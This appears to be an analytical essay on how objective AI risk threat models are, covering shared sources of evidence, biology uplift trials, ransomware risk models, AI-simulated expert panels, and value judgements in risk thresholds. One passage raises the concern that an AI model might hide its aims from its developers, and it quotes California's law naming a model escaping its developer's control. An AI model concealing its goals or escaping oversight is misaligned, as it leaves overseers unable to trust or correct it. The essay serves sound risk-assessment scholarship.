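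METR has proposed tiers that include government bodies, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR acknowledges that a duty to disclose could discourage developers from looking for risks. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for those who report a danger in good faith before they have a remedy, which would reduce that problem. A regulator could also require certain tests, so that developers could not avoid finding risks by skipping them.

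The redacted evidence about Anthropic's research would make a good first trial. A second group, with different training and no ties to METR, could study the same material under the same confidentiality rules and make its own estimate before seeing METR's reasoning. Both groups would publish only their estimates and their confidence in them. If one group estimated 1.3 and the other 3, the public would learn, without seeing the hidden evidence, that it was ambiguous.

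METR's published reviews itemise each objection and label it minor, significant or critical. Developers should publicly answer each objection before they decide on a release. Where an objection concerns secret information, they could still publish its severity and whether they had resolved it. METR's review of the August report appeared twelve weeks after the report itself, so the public record should also show which objections a company received before it released a model and which came too late.

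## When do separate lines of evidence really support one another?

A claim gains convergent objectivity when several different kinds of evidence support it. A second group of reviewers could catch mistakes in METR's reasoning by studying the redacted evidence that METR saw at Anthropic. But if that evidence were misleading, it would probably mislead both groups in the same way. Guarding against that would require testing the same claim with different evidence, such as an experiment on how much faster researchers work with AI.

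Douglas requires the methods to be independent, so that no single source of error affects them all, and refers readers to a 1989 study by the philosopher Peter Kosso for the details. Two thermometers from the same faulty batch can agree to a tenth of a degree and both be wrong. Douglas also warns that agreement can be only apparent, because several unrelated causes may combine to produce it. If reports of phishing rise in the same year that AI models' language skills improve, AI may be the reason, but so may a new law that makes firms report more attacks.

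### What a shared source costs

Suppose three findings are each three times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply, so together they favour the claim by 27 to one, and someone who began 50% sure of it should now be about 96% sure. If all three restate the same benchmark score, they favour the claim by only three to one, and the same person should be 75% sure.

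Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because nobody knows whether the findings share a fault. Suppose each finding turns up 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false, but there is also a 10% chance of a common fault that would produce all three findings either way. The combined ratio is then

(0.9 × 0.75³ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.25³ + 0.1) ≈ 4.2.

A one-in-ten chance of a common fault reduces the ratio from 27 to about four. Adding more findings of the same kind lowers it slightly further if they all agree, to 3.7 with four findings and 3.1 with five. Evidence of this quality should occasionally point the wrong way, so when it never does, a common fault becomes the more likely explanation.

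A similar calculation applies to panels of experts. If all the experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then the average of *n* experts is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For nine experts with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 9/5, or 1.8. Adding a hundred more experts like them would raise the figure only to 1.98, and no number of them could raise it above 2. But a single extra estimate that is as accurate as one expert's, with unrelated errors, would raise it to 2.8 if the organisers weighted it properly.

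The 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the correlation for SaferAI's nine experts, because that would require comparing their estimates with true answers. Test questions like Cooke's could supply some of those answers.

### Five sources and how they overlap

Jackson and colleagues sort the data for AI risk models into three types: experimental, historical and expert. A finer division makes the overlaps easier to see. An *uplift trial* here means an experiment in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it.

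| Source | What it offers | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What an AI model can do on set tasks | Experts, who write many of the questions |
| Uplift trials | How much AI helps people do something | Often benchmarks, when organisers use them to choose the AI models or the tasks |
| Incident records | Attacks that someone noticed and reported | Investigators' judgement of whether AI played a part |
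| Expert judgement | Estimates for steps that nobody has measured | Benchmarks, trials, incident records and personal experience |
| AI-simulated experts | The same kind of estimates, at low cost | The briefing that human experts would get, and training text that includes much of the published evidence |

SaferAI's ransomware model uses four of these sources, but they overlap heavily. Past incidents went into the baseline. The human experts and the AI-simulated ones both started from that baseline, and both inferred AI's effect from Cybench and BountyBench.

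Expert judgement is never a completely separate source because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, experts struggle to give informed estimates without some data to start from. But experts can also add evidence of their own. For example, someone who has spent years cleaning up after ransomware attacks knows about cases that never reached a public database. That experience counts as a separate line of evidence only if the expert's written reasons show that the estimate came from it.

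### How much does AI help a novice in biology?

Many biological threat models include a step in which someone with little training must do skilled laboratory work. Benchmarks, forecasts and two trials provide evidence about how much AI helps with this step.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology. By 2025, the leading AI model scored higher on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

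*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But this forecast and a high score on the test are not two separate reasons to expect a fivefold increase in risk. The forecast is an opinion about what a high score would mean, so if the test is a poor guide to danger, the forecast loses much of its support too.

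*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well novices did computer-based biology tasks with AI. The 57 participants worked on hard problems, some for up to 13 hours, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts. The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

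This trial is only partly independent of the benchmarks, because its problems came from them. Some came from the Virology Capabilities Test, whose lead author, Jasper Götting, was also on the trial's team. The trial adds evidence that novices can get good answers from AI, but it can't show whether those answers are useful in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble stages in building a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models had no safety filters, and the organisers supplied the equipment and materials. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed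 the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people finished to draw much from the comparison alone. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes that there was probably no large effect.

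Hong and colleagues divided the tasks in this trial into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached 21 of them. These comparisons aren't independent, because the steps in each task come in sequence, and anyone who reaches the sixth has already passed the first five. A lead at the start therefore tends to reappear at every later step, so chance could explain the pattern much more easily than if the comparisons were independent. By the team's own model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is good evidence but far from certainty.

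### Where the biological evidence agrees

Both trials suggest that AI probably gives novices some help, but they differ on how much. The 95% range for the computer trial runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so it begins almost exactly where the laboratory range ends. The results can both be right, because answering a question and growing cells are different tasks, but the computer result is not a reliable estimate of the laboratory one.

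Wrong advice and a lack of practical know-how both seem to have held back participants in the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Laboratory work also takes know-how that text can't convey, which may explain why both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

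The difference matters for forecasting because a better chatbot might help novices if they failed partly because of bad advice, but would not help them much if they lacked only manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, though this is again a result about answers. Neither trial tested the AI models of late 2026, so the best laboratory evidence describes AI that is more than a year old.

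The laboratory trial also provided a rare test of forecasts. Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Their predictions were about five times too high for the AI group and nearly twice too high for the other. Yet the trial does not refute their view of uplift. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% range for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

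Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's answers. Forecasters should learn from a trial, but their new agreement is not further evidence for what the trial found. A threat model that cites both the trial and the revised forecasts counts the trial twice.

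The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently thought that an outbreak depends on much besides laboratory skill. No trial with novices can test that judgement, so expert opinion is still the only evidence for the link from skill to epidemics.

### What cyber incidents have confirmed

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so incident records should provide the independent check that biology lacks. They have confirmed one important claim, that AI-assisted attacks are possible in practice. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025, including one that Anthropic reported, in which AI gave attackers meaningful help. This evidence doesn't depend on a benchmark or a forecast.

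The records give much less support to SaferAI's choice of scenarios. The team started its list of attack types from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, so finding the same types in incident databases afterwards would confirm very little. New incidents could still count against the list if they followed a route that none of the scenarios covers.

Claims about bottlenecks, such as SaferAI's ranking of the attack stages that AI helps most, remain largely unconfirmed. Checking them requires knowing what AI contributed at each stage of many attacks. As Jackson and colleagues explain, records often show that an incident occurred but not which tools or AI capabilities the attackers used. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when another source has confirmed it.

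Estimating step probabilities from success rates requires a count of failed attacks, which often go unnoticed. AI developers also choose which cases of misuse to publish, and participants in Jackson's workshop worried that developers highlight their successes.

Incidents have not confirmed SaferAI's result that AI raised the total risk in seven of nine scenarios. Even a sharp rise in ransomware losses would not by itself confirm it, because the rise could also come from more criminals, larger ransom demands or better reporting. Investigators could narrow these explanations down by recording, for each stage of an attack, whether they found signs of AI use, found none, or could not tell. Without the third option, a database would count every unexamined attack as one without AI.

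### AI models as simulated experts

SaferAI simulated a panel by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Murray and colleagues then compared the simulated panel's answers on the ransomware model with the human panel's.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were up to 70% lower. The two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

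Such similar panels can produce very different totals because the model multiplies their estimates. If the simulated experts estimate two quantities 70% lower than the human experts do and agree on everything else, their total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the human figure. Lowering each of the five step probabilities by 6% would reduce the total by only about a quarter.

The agreement on probabilities is weaker support than it looks. Both panels saw the same baseline figures and the same benchmark tasks, and the 100% ceiling limits how far apart their answers can be. The agreement suggests that AI can imitate a human panel on such questions, but it doesn't show that either panel is right.

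The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI model than from a less capable one, although the question stated that the more capable model could do everything the other could. The human panel mostly avoided this mistake. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have reacted to how relevant each task was to the attack. They also point out that the humans saw all the tasks together, which may have led them to give steadily rising answers.

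### Do AI models share their errors?

Several personas make a simulated panel look varied, but in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), changing the persona affected the answers less than changing the AI model. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Two personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same persona on the two models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After each panel had seen a summary of its own answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

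Five personas on one AI model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.1 independent experts. Running the study on models from several companies helps more, but those models can also share errors, as they did in the ransomware study.

The briefing gave two figures for ransom payments: 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The experts were supposed to estimate how AI would change the second figure. In both AI panels, four of the five personas instead started from the product of the two, which is $165,000. OpenAI's model and Anthropic's model therefore both gave estimates below the baseline, and someone who saw only the numbers might have taken this agreement as evidence that the human experts' estimates were too high. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates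 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. Opus 4.1's estimates were close to the human median at the lowest level but 1.7 times as high at the highest.

Training data may cause shared errors that are harder to find. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated estimates were biased towards situations well represented in the training text. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public writing. If that writing describes famous ransomware groups in detail and hardly mentions small ones, all the models may overlook the small ones.

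AI panels do have some forecasting skill. Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict AI agents' success rates on three cyber benchmarks, holding back one result at a time. The two leading models were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other results. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels had been using what they knew about particular AI systems. That knowledge is useful, but predicting how well an AI agent solves puzzles is a different task from predicting how many people will take up crime.

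Jackson and colleagues further object that the system used to estimate the danger is the same kind of system that poses it, a problem they call epistemic circularity. This may not matter much for ransomware, since an AI model has no obvious stake in how many firms pay, but it matters a great deal for loss of control. If the concern is that an AI model might hide its aims from its developers, its own estimate of that risk is weak evidence, and a second model with similar training may not be a safe check on it.

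A more ordinary kind of circularity can also arise when later AI models learn a published threat model's numbers in training and repeat them when asked for an independent estimate. Lorenz and Fritz reduced this problem in their cyber comparisons by choosing human studies that appeared after the AI models' training data ended. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so a replication by a team with no connection to that study would be useful.

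### When risk models agree

The 2026 workshop's proposal to run several risk models relies on agreement between the models as well as disagreement. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions give similar estimates.

Climate scientists have worked with groups of models for decades. In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) asked whether agreement among models shows that a prediction is probably true, whether it should make scientists significantly more confident in the prediction, and whether it makes their evidence more secure. She concluded that, for interesting predictions about future climate, none of these followed from agreement among the models of the time.

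Her three questions are useful for AI risk models too. When models agree, their shared prediction is true if at least one of them is right, but no AI risk model has a record of successful predictions that would give us reason to think one is. Agreement should raise confidence only if the models would probably have disagreed had the claim been false, which is doubtful if they all use the same benchmarks. Agreement protects a conclusion against a mistaken assumption only if some of the models don't make that assumption, so agreement among five models that all leave out defenders' reactions can't show that those reactions don't matter.

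Jackson and colleagues mention *Bayesian model averaging* as a way to make a group of models more reliable. This method, which weather forecasters use, combines the models' predictions and gives more weight to models that have predicted well. Forecasters can do this because they learn every day whether it rained. AI risk modellers could do something similar for phishing or common ransomware if they had better records, but they have no outcomes they could use to weight models of an engineered pandemic.

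The paper also suggests that groups could share standard components, such as a common description of how attackers behave, to save effort and make their models easier to compare. That would probably be worth doing, but it would make the models less independent, since any error in a shared component would affect every model that uses it. A group that reuses another's description of attackers can no longer count their agreement about attackers as evidence.

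The philosopher Corey Dethier accepts Parker's conclusion in general but argues that agreement is a better guide when the competing claims exclude one another. Many claims about size can be true together, such as "AI raises ransomware losses by at least half" and "AI at least doubles ransomware losses." If three models put the increase at 101%, 103% and 105%, they all agree that losses at least double, but a small overestimate common to all three would make that claim false. If the question is whether email filters or faster software updates would prevent more harm, at most one answer can be right, so agreement is easier to interpret.

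The workshop's proposal is stronger on disagreement between models. If two models of the same attack differ by a factor of 50, at least one must be badly wrong, whether or not they share data. Running several models is therefore a good way to find errors, even when their agreement does little to confirm an estimate.

### Why rankings may agree when the numbers do not

Suppose one risk model puts yearly losses from an attack at $10 million and another puts them at $500 million. In both models, three possible safeguards would prevent 40%, 25% and 10% of the losses. The safeguards would save $4 million, $2.5 million and $1 million in the first model, and $200 million, $125 million and $50 million in the second. Each saving is fifty times larger in the second model, but the safeguards rank in the same order because whatever causes the difference multiplies all three savings equally.

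Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accuracy does. That is true for someone deciding what to fund first from a fixed budget, but not for someone who has to set the budget. If the best safeguard costs $20 million a year, only one of the two models justifies buying it.

Models rank safeguards differently when they disagree about the share of risk from each route, whatever the total. A model in which most intruders arrive through phishing will rank email filters higher, while one in which most exploit software flaws will rank faster updates higher. As with the chemical safety teams in the ASSURANCE project, agreement on a ranking depends on a shared approach.

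A matching order can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Three safeguards can be ranked in only six ways, so two random rankings would match one time in six. With five safeguards, the chance falls to one in 120. Sometimes the question itself determines the order. In an earlier SaferAI study, experts estimated the chance that criminals could develop malware with AI models of increasing ability. Lorenz and Fritz found that Claude's estimates were well above those of one human panel but rose in the same order. Both sets of estimates had to rise in that order because each AI model in the question could do everything the previous one could.

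### Making the evidence more independent

Organisers can create some independence by dividing the evidence. One panel could estimate AI's effect on ransomware from benchmark results, while another used only incident reports and trials with human participants. Suppose each panel has four experts, with an error correlation of 0.5 within each panel and none between the panels. Each panel is then worth 1.6 independent experts, and the two together are worth 3.2. A single panel of eight experts with the same evidence would be worth 1.8. Each of the separate panels might make larger errors because it sees only part of the evidence, which would offset some of the gain, but the organisers could afterwards give everyone the full evidence and ask for a final estimate.

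The estimates experts make before they talk to each other are more independent than their final ones, and Murray and colleagues already collect these initial estimates. Forecasts are most useful when experts make them before seeing a trial's results, as they did for the laboratory trial.

The easiest improvement would be to publish a map of dependencies, listing the benchmarks, incident reports, trials, earlier estimates and people behind every number in a risk model. Readers could then remove one source and see what evidence is left. Lorenz and Fritz did something like this when they removed information from their AI panels' briefings and ran the estimates again, which is much easier with simulated experts than with nine busy professionals.

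Every estimate of AI's effect in SaferAI's ransomware model depends on either Cybench or BountyBench. Without those two benchmarks, a reader would still have the baseline but no estimate of uplift. In the biological case, a reader without the virology test would lose part of the computer trial and much of the basis for the fivefold forecast, but would keep the laboratory trial and its estimate of 1.4.

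## Do value judgements make a threat model less objective?

More independent evidence would make an estimate of AI risk more reliable, but it wouldn't settle how much harm is too much, or whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Those are value judgements, and anyone who builds or uses a threat model has to make some. According to the *value-free ideal* of science, moral and political values should play no part in justifying a finding. Dressel (2022) reports that this ideal has dramatically lost support among philosophers in recent years. The ideal still has defenders, and the dispute affects how experts should report the risks of AI.

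### Where the values are

Modellers first choose which harms to include. Jackson and colleagues limit their review of risk modelling to catastrophic misuse and parts of loss of control, and they say they leave out job losses and biased algorithms. That limit is reasonable for a paper, but a government that modelled only the harms covered in the review would have decided, perhaps without discussing it, that those harms matter most.

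The unit of harm is another choice. Murray and colleagues use expected yearly damage, under which an attack that costs $10 million every year is as bad as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing $10 billion. Many people would fear the second more. Jackson and colleagues describe a different output, the probability that harm exceeds a set limit within a set period. With a limit of $1 billion, that probability is zero for the first attack and 0.1% a year for the second.

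An estimate can be a best guess or a cautious bound. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an expert's best guess is that each succeeds half the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 3% of the time. If the expert cautiously answers 70% for each step instead, the estimate for the whole attack is about 17%. Either figure can be useful, but a reader who mistakes the second for a best guess will think the attack is more than five times as likely as the expert does.

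SaferAI's ransomware model combines experts' best guesses with modelling choices that push the estimate in different directions. The team's assumptions that AI safeguards fail and defences stay the same tend to raise the estimate, while counting harm only in dollars tends to lower it. The total is therefore neither a pure best guess nor a dependable upper bound.

Even terms that sound technical can contain value judgements. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition prioritises paid work, which is a value judgement. It would also be a poor starting point for a biological threat model, because an AI system could be very good at designing pathogens long before it could do most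 paid jobs.

### California's threshold

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a threshold in numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds:

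- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

Anyone can check whether an incident killed more than 50 people, so the rule is fairly objective in the procedural sense. But no evidence could show that 50 is the right number. An earlier draft set the limit at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion limit for damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. If legislators thought the casualty and damage limits were equally serious, they valued each casualty at $10 million of property in the draft and $20 million in the final law. They may not have had an exchange rate in mind, but anyone who compares the two kinds of harm needs one.

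Other definitions of catastrophe are far stricter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, and the MIT-led Delphi study used more than a million deaths. Two experts could agree about what AI will do and still disagree about whether it poses a catastrophic risk.

The single-incident rule matters as much as the numbers. If criminals used AI in 5,000 ransomware attacks that cost $300,000 each, the total damage would be $1.5 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. SaferAI's method would count the full $1.5 billion. The law also specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely, so a developer still has to decide how probable a risk must be before it is "material".

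### The argument from inductive risk

So far, the value judgements concern what to measure and where to draw a line. A defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of them and say that the science happens in between. The argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, is meant to show that values are needed there too. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version:

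1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that may have defects. We should want to be much surer that the drug isn't lethal than that the buckles are free of defects.

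A simple calculation makes the fourth step exact. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system is dangerous, *L* the cost of wrongly calling it safe, and *D* the cost of wrongly calling it dangerous. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost when *p* × *L* is less than (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means when

p < D / (D + L).

If wrongly calling the system safe is as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 50%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. The 50% cut-off for "unlikely" in Anthropic's staff survey would make sense as a test of safety only if missing the danger were no worse than a false alarm.

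In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas adds that we already expect people to weigh the consequences of their errors. Emergency rooms treat many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go free. She sees no good reason to exempt scientists, because society doesn't value knowledge above everything else. It restricts experiments on people and has cancelled expensive research projects.

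### Experts report, others decide

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step of Rudner's argument. He held that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet vaccinating monkeys but not for a doctor vaccinating children. A scientist can serve both by reporting the probability, but not by simply accepting the vaccine as safe.

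The same separation works for AI. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent an AI-assisted attack that otherwise has a 0.5% chance of happening. If the attack would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $500 million and the precaution is not worth its price. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $5 billion and the precaution is well worth its price. The probability is 0.5% in both cases, but the risk is "acceptable" only in the first. An expert who reported only "acceptable" would hide the assumed cost of the attack, which others might want to judge differently.

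Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) gives a democratic reason for keeping the roles apart. If experts' moral views shape the findings that politicians rely on, a handful of unelected people influence society's goals. Betz also avoids a weakness in Jeffrey's proposal, which requires a probability for everything, by letting experts hedge in other ways. They can give a range, use several models, say only that an outcome is possible, or make a result conditional on a stated assumption. He argues that findings hedged enough are as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic.

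His example is the guidance that the IPCC, the international climate panel, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a different kind of statement for each. AI risk modellers could easily adopt something similar. A panel that can't agree on a probability could report an order of magnitude, or say that it doesn't know.

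### Values inside the estimate

Rudner anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who says a probability is 0.5% accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.5%, and so has to decide again whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Jeffrey seems right that a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But before publishing a number, someone must still decide that the estimate is good enough to release and that another month of work isn't worth the delay.

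Douglas objects, more practically, that value judgements affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Three other groups re-examined the slides over the next fourteen years and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. A pathologist who calls a borderline slide cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while one who calls it healthy risks leaving people exposed. One industry-sponsored re-examination helped weaken water standards in Maine.

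Investigators of cyberattacks face the same problem when the signs of AI use are unclear. Betz would have them report that uncertainty. Suppose that 20 of 200 attacks show clear signs of AI, 100 show none, and investigators can't tell about the other 80. They can report that AI played a part in between 10% and 50% of the attacks, without deciding whether it is worse to count an attack that didn't involve AI or to miss one that did.

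This works for one number but less well for a chain of them. If each of five steps has a probability between 10% and 50%, the probability that all five happen is between 0.001% and about 3%. With $1 trillion at stake, the $1 billion precaution breaks even at 0.1%, which is inside that range. The modellers could narrow the range by arguing that all five probabilities are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. But then they must decide how unlikely a combination has to be before they leave it out, and that depends on what would happen if they were wrong.

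Choosing a model raises a similar difficulty. Toxicologists disagree about whether some carcinogens are harmless below a certain dose, and the available data often fit more than one answer. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that such reasonable disagreement, more than the consequences of errors, makes the value-free ideal self-defeating in risk assessment. If several technically sound methods favour different policies, using a sound method isn't enough to keep politics out of the answer. An AI risk modeller has even more freedom to choose, because nobody has shown which kind of model suits which kind of risk.

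Advisers also have to put their results into a form that others can use, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that they can't do this without value judgements. SaferAI's experts, for example, had to turn vague beliefs into a lowest and a highest plausible value. An expert who worries about missing a danger may set the highest value higher than an equally informed colleague would. One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC, his main example, still has to "translate" claims.

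How far each side is right depends on the claim. Betz's approach suits possibility claims, since experts need only say that a pathway is consistent with everything they know. Jeffrey's suits steps with plenty of data, such as the share of phishing emails that people open, where almost any reasonable method would give a similar figure. Neither works as well for the total risk of an unprecedented attack, because a fully hedged estimate may be too broad to guide a decision, and legislators are less able than the experts to narrow it.

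*Inductive Risk*, a survey of the debate, notes that the argument from inductive risk mainly affects cases where a claim has foreseeable practical consequences and where withholding judgement or leaving it to others is undesirable. A developer's threat model for a release decision fits that description, because the company has to act one way or the other. An academic panel that publishes estimates for general use is freer to withhold judgement.

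### Weighing errors and replacing evidence

Douglas does not allow people to choose whichever number suits their politics, even if values are unavoidable. They may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, given the consequences of being wrong, but not in place of evidence. That prohibition is the rule behind her detached objectivity.

A researcher whose evidence supports a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe may argue that 1% is far too high for something so terrible and that companies should stop until it is lower. But if she reports 10% because she thinks 1% won't frighten anyone, she has put her values in place of evidence. Similarly, an executive may say that the chance is 1% and that the product's benefits justify it. Many people would find that outrageous, but they would know what risk he was defending. If he reports 0.01% because the launch date is close, they can't tell how much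 risk he is asking them to accept.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows the harm the second kind of mistake can do. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold could make the rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Wanting to launch on time may be a reason to accept more risk, but it isn't evidence about whether the seals would hold in the cold.

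One way to test an estimate is to imagine that the stakes change while the evidence stays the same. An expert's recommendation may then change, but their best guess shouldn't. Another test is whether they check welcome and unwelcome results equally hard. Anthropic didn't do this in its survey, where it followed up only the worrying answers. Concern about missing a danger would have been a reason to follow up the reassuring answers instead.

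The distinction is less sharp than these examples suggest, because legitimate values can mislead people almost as badly as wishful thinking does if nobody discloses them. A pathologist who fears for public health may count every doubtful slide as cancer. By Douglas's standard this can be a legitimate way to weigh errors, but the resulting cancer rate will look like plain evidence to anyone who reads only the summary. If a second group then adds its own safety margin, regulators will have been cautious twice without knowing it.

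### How low should the bar be?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies this reasoning to extinction. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Dismissing a real threat from AI would do vastly more harm than investigating an imaginary one, so people who want to set the concern aside carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it.

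Price suggests commercial flying as a guide to the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. He assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit. Almost everyone who has estimated the AI risk puts it higher. David Thorstad's estimate for Joe Carlsmith's path to disaster by 2070, about as sceptical as published estimates get, is 0.00002%, or one in five million. That is still twice Price's limit, although a risk over half a century and a risk per flight aren't strictly comparable.

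Price was responding to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial's worry is reasonable, because attention and money are limited. Price replies that governments can work on both, and that rules for one will often affect the other. He also considers the objection that a low bar could prohibit almost anything if someone claims a big enough disaster. He answers that many leading AI scientists are worried, and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny.

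That answer is good enough to justify investigating the risk. It is a weaker case for stopping AI development, because the same experts' probabilities differ enormously and nobody can test them soon. It would take centuries without a catastrophe to distinguish even a 0.1% annual risk from a 1% one, so no developer could show that its risk is below one in ten million. Requiring this before release would amount to a ban. A low bar for taking a risk seriously can also count against precautions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, and under Price's principle, we must take that seriously too if there is even a small chance that they are right.

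European law starts instead from proportionality. Mougan and colleagues explain that the burden of a required evaluation must not clearly outweigh its benefit, so a regulator can err by demanding too much as well as too little. The law also contains a precautionary principle, which gives considerable weight to testing until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They accept that striking this balance takes normative judgement as well as science. Proportionality therefore still involves values, but it makes the regulator consider the burden of a false alarm, which Price mostly leaves out.

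### Making the values visible

Rudner thought objectivity was still possible, and that it lay at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains. Betz recommends making results conditional on stated values, and points out that Douglas does too. Both sides of the dispute can therefore support much the same improvements to a threat model.

Modellers should begin by stating the model's purpose. A company that wants to rank safeguards needs best guesses, because using cautious estimates at only some steps can change the ranking. A regulator that wants assurance before a release may need an upper bound. The same number rarely serves both purposes. Once modellers know the purpose, they can say which mistakes they most want to avoid.

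A threat model should also report its best and cautious estimates separately and list each cautious assumption. For example, SaferAI's team could run its ransomware model once assuming that criminals can get round AI safeguards and once assuming that the safeguards stop half of the criminals. Readers would then see how much of the total comes from caution.

Finally, modellers can recalculate the result under different value judgements. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would prevent an attack that would kill 10,000 people and destroy $20 billion of property. The best estimate of the attack's probability is 0.5% and the cautious estimate is 2%. The table gives the expected loss for three dollar values of a life.

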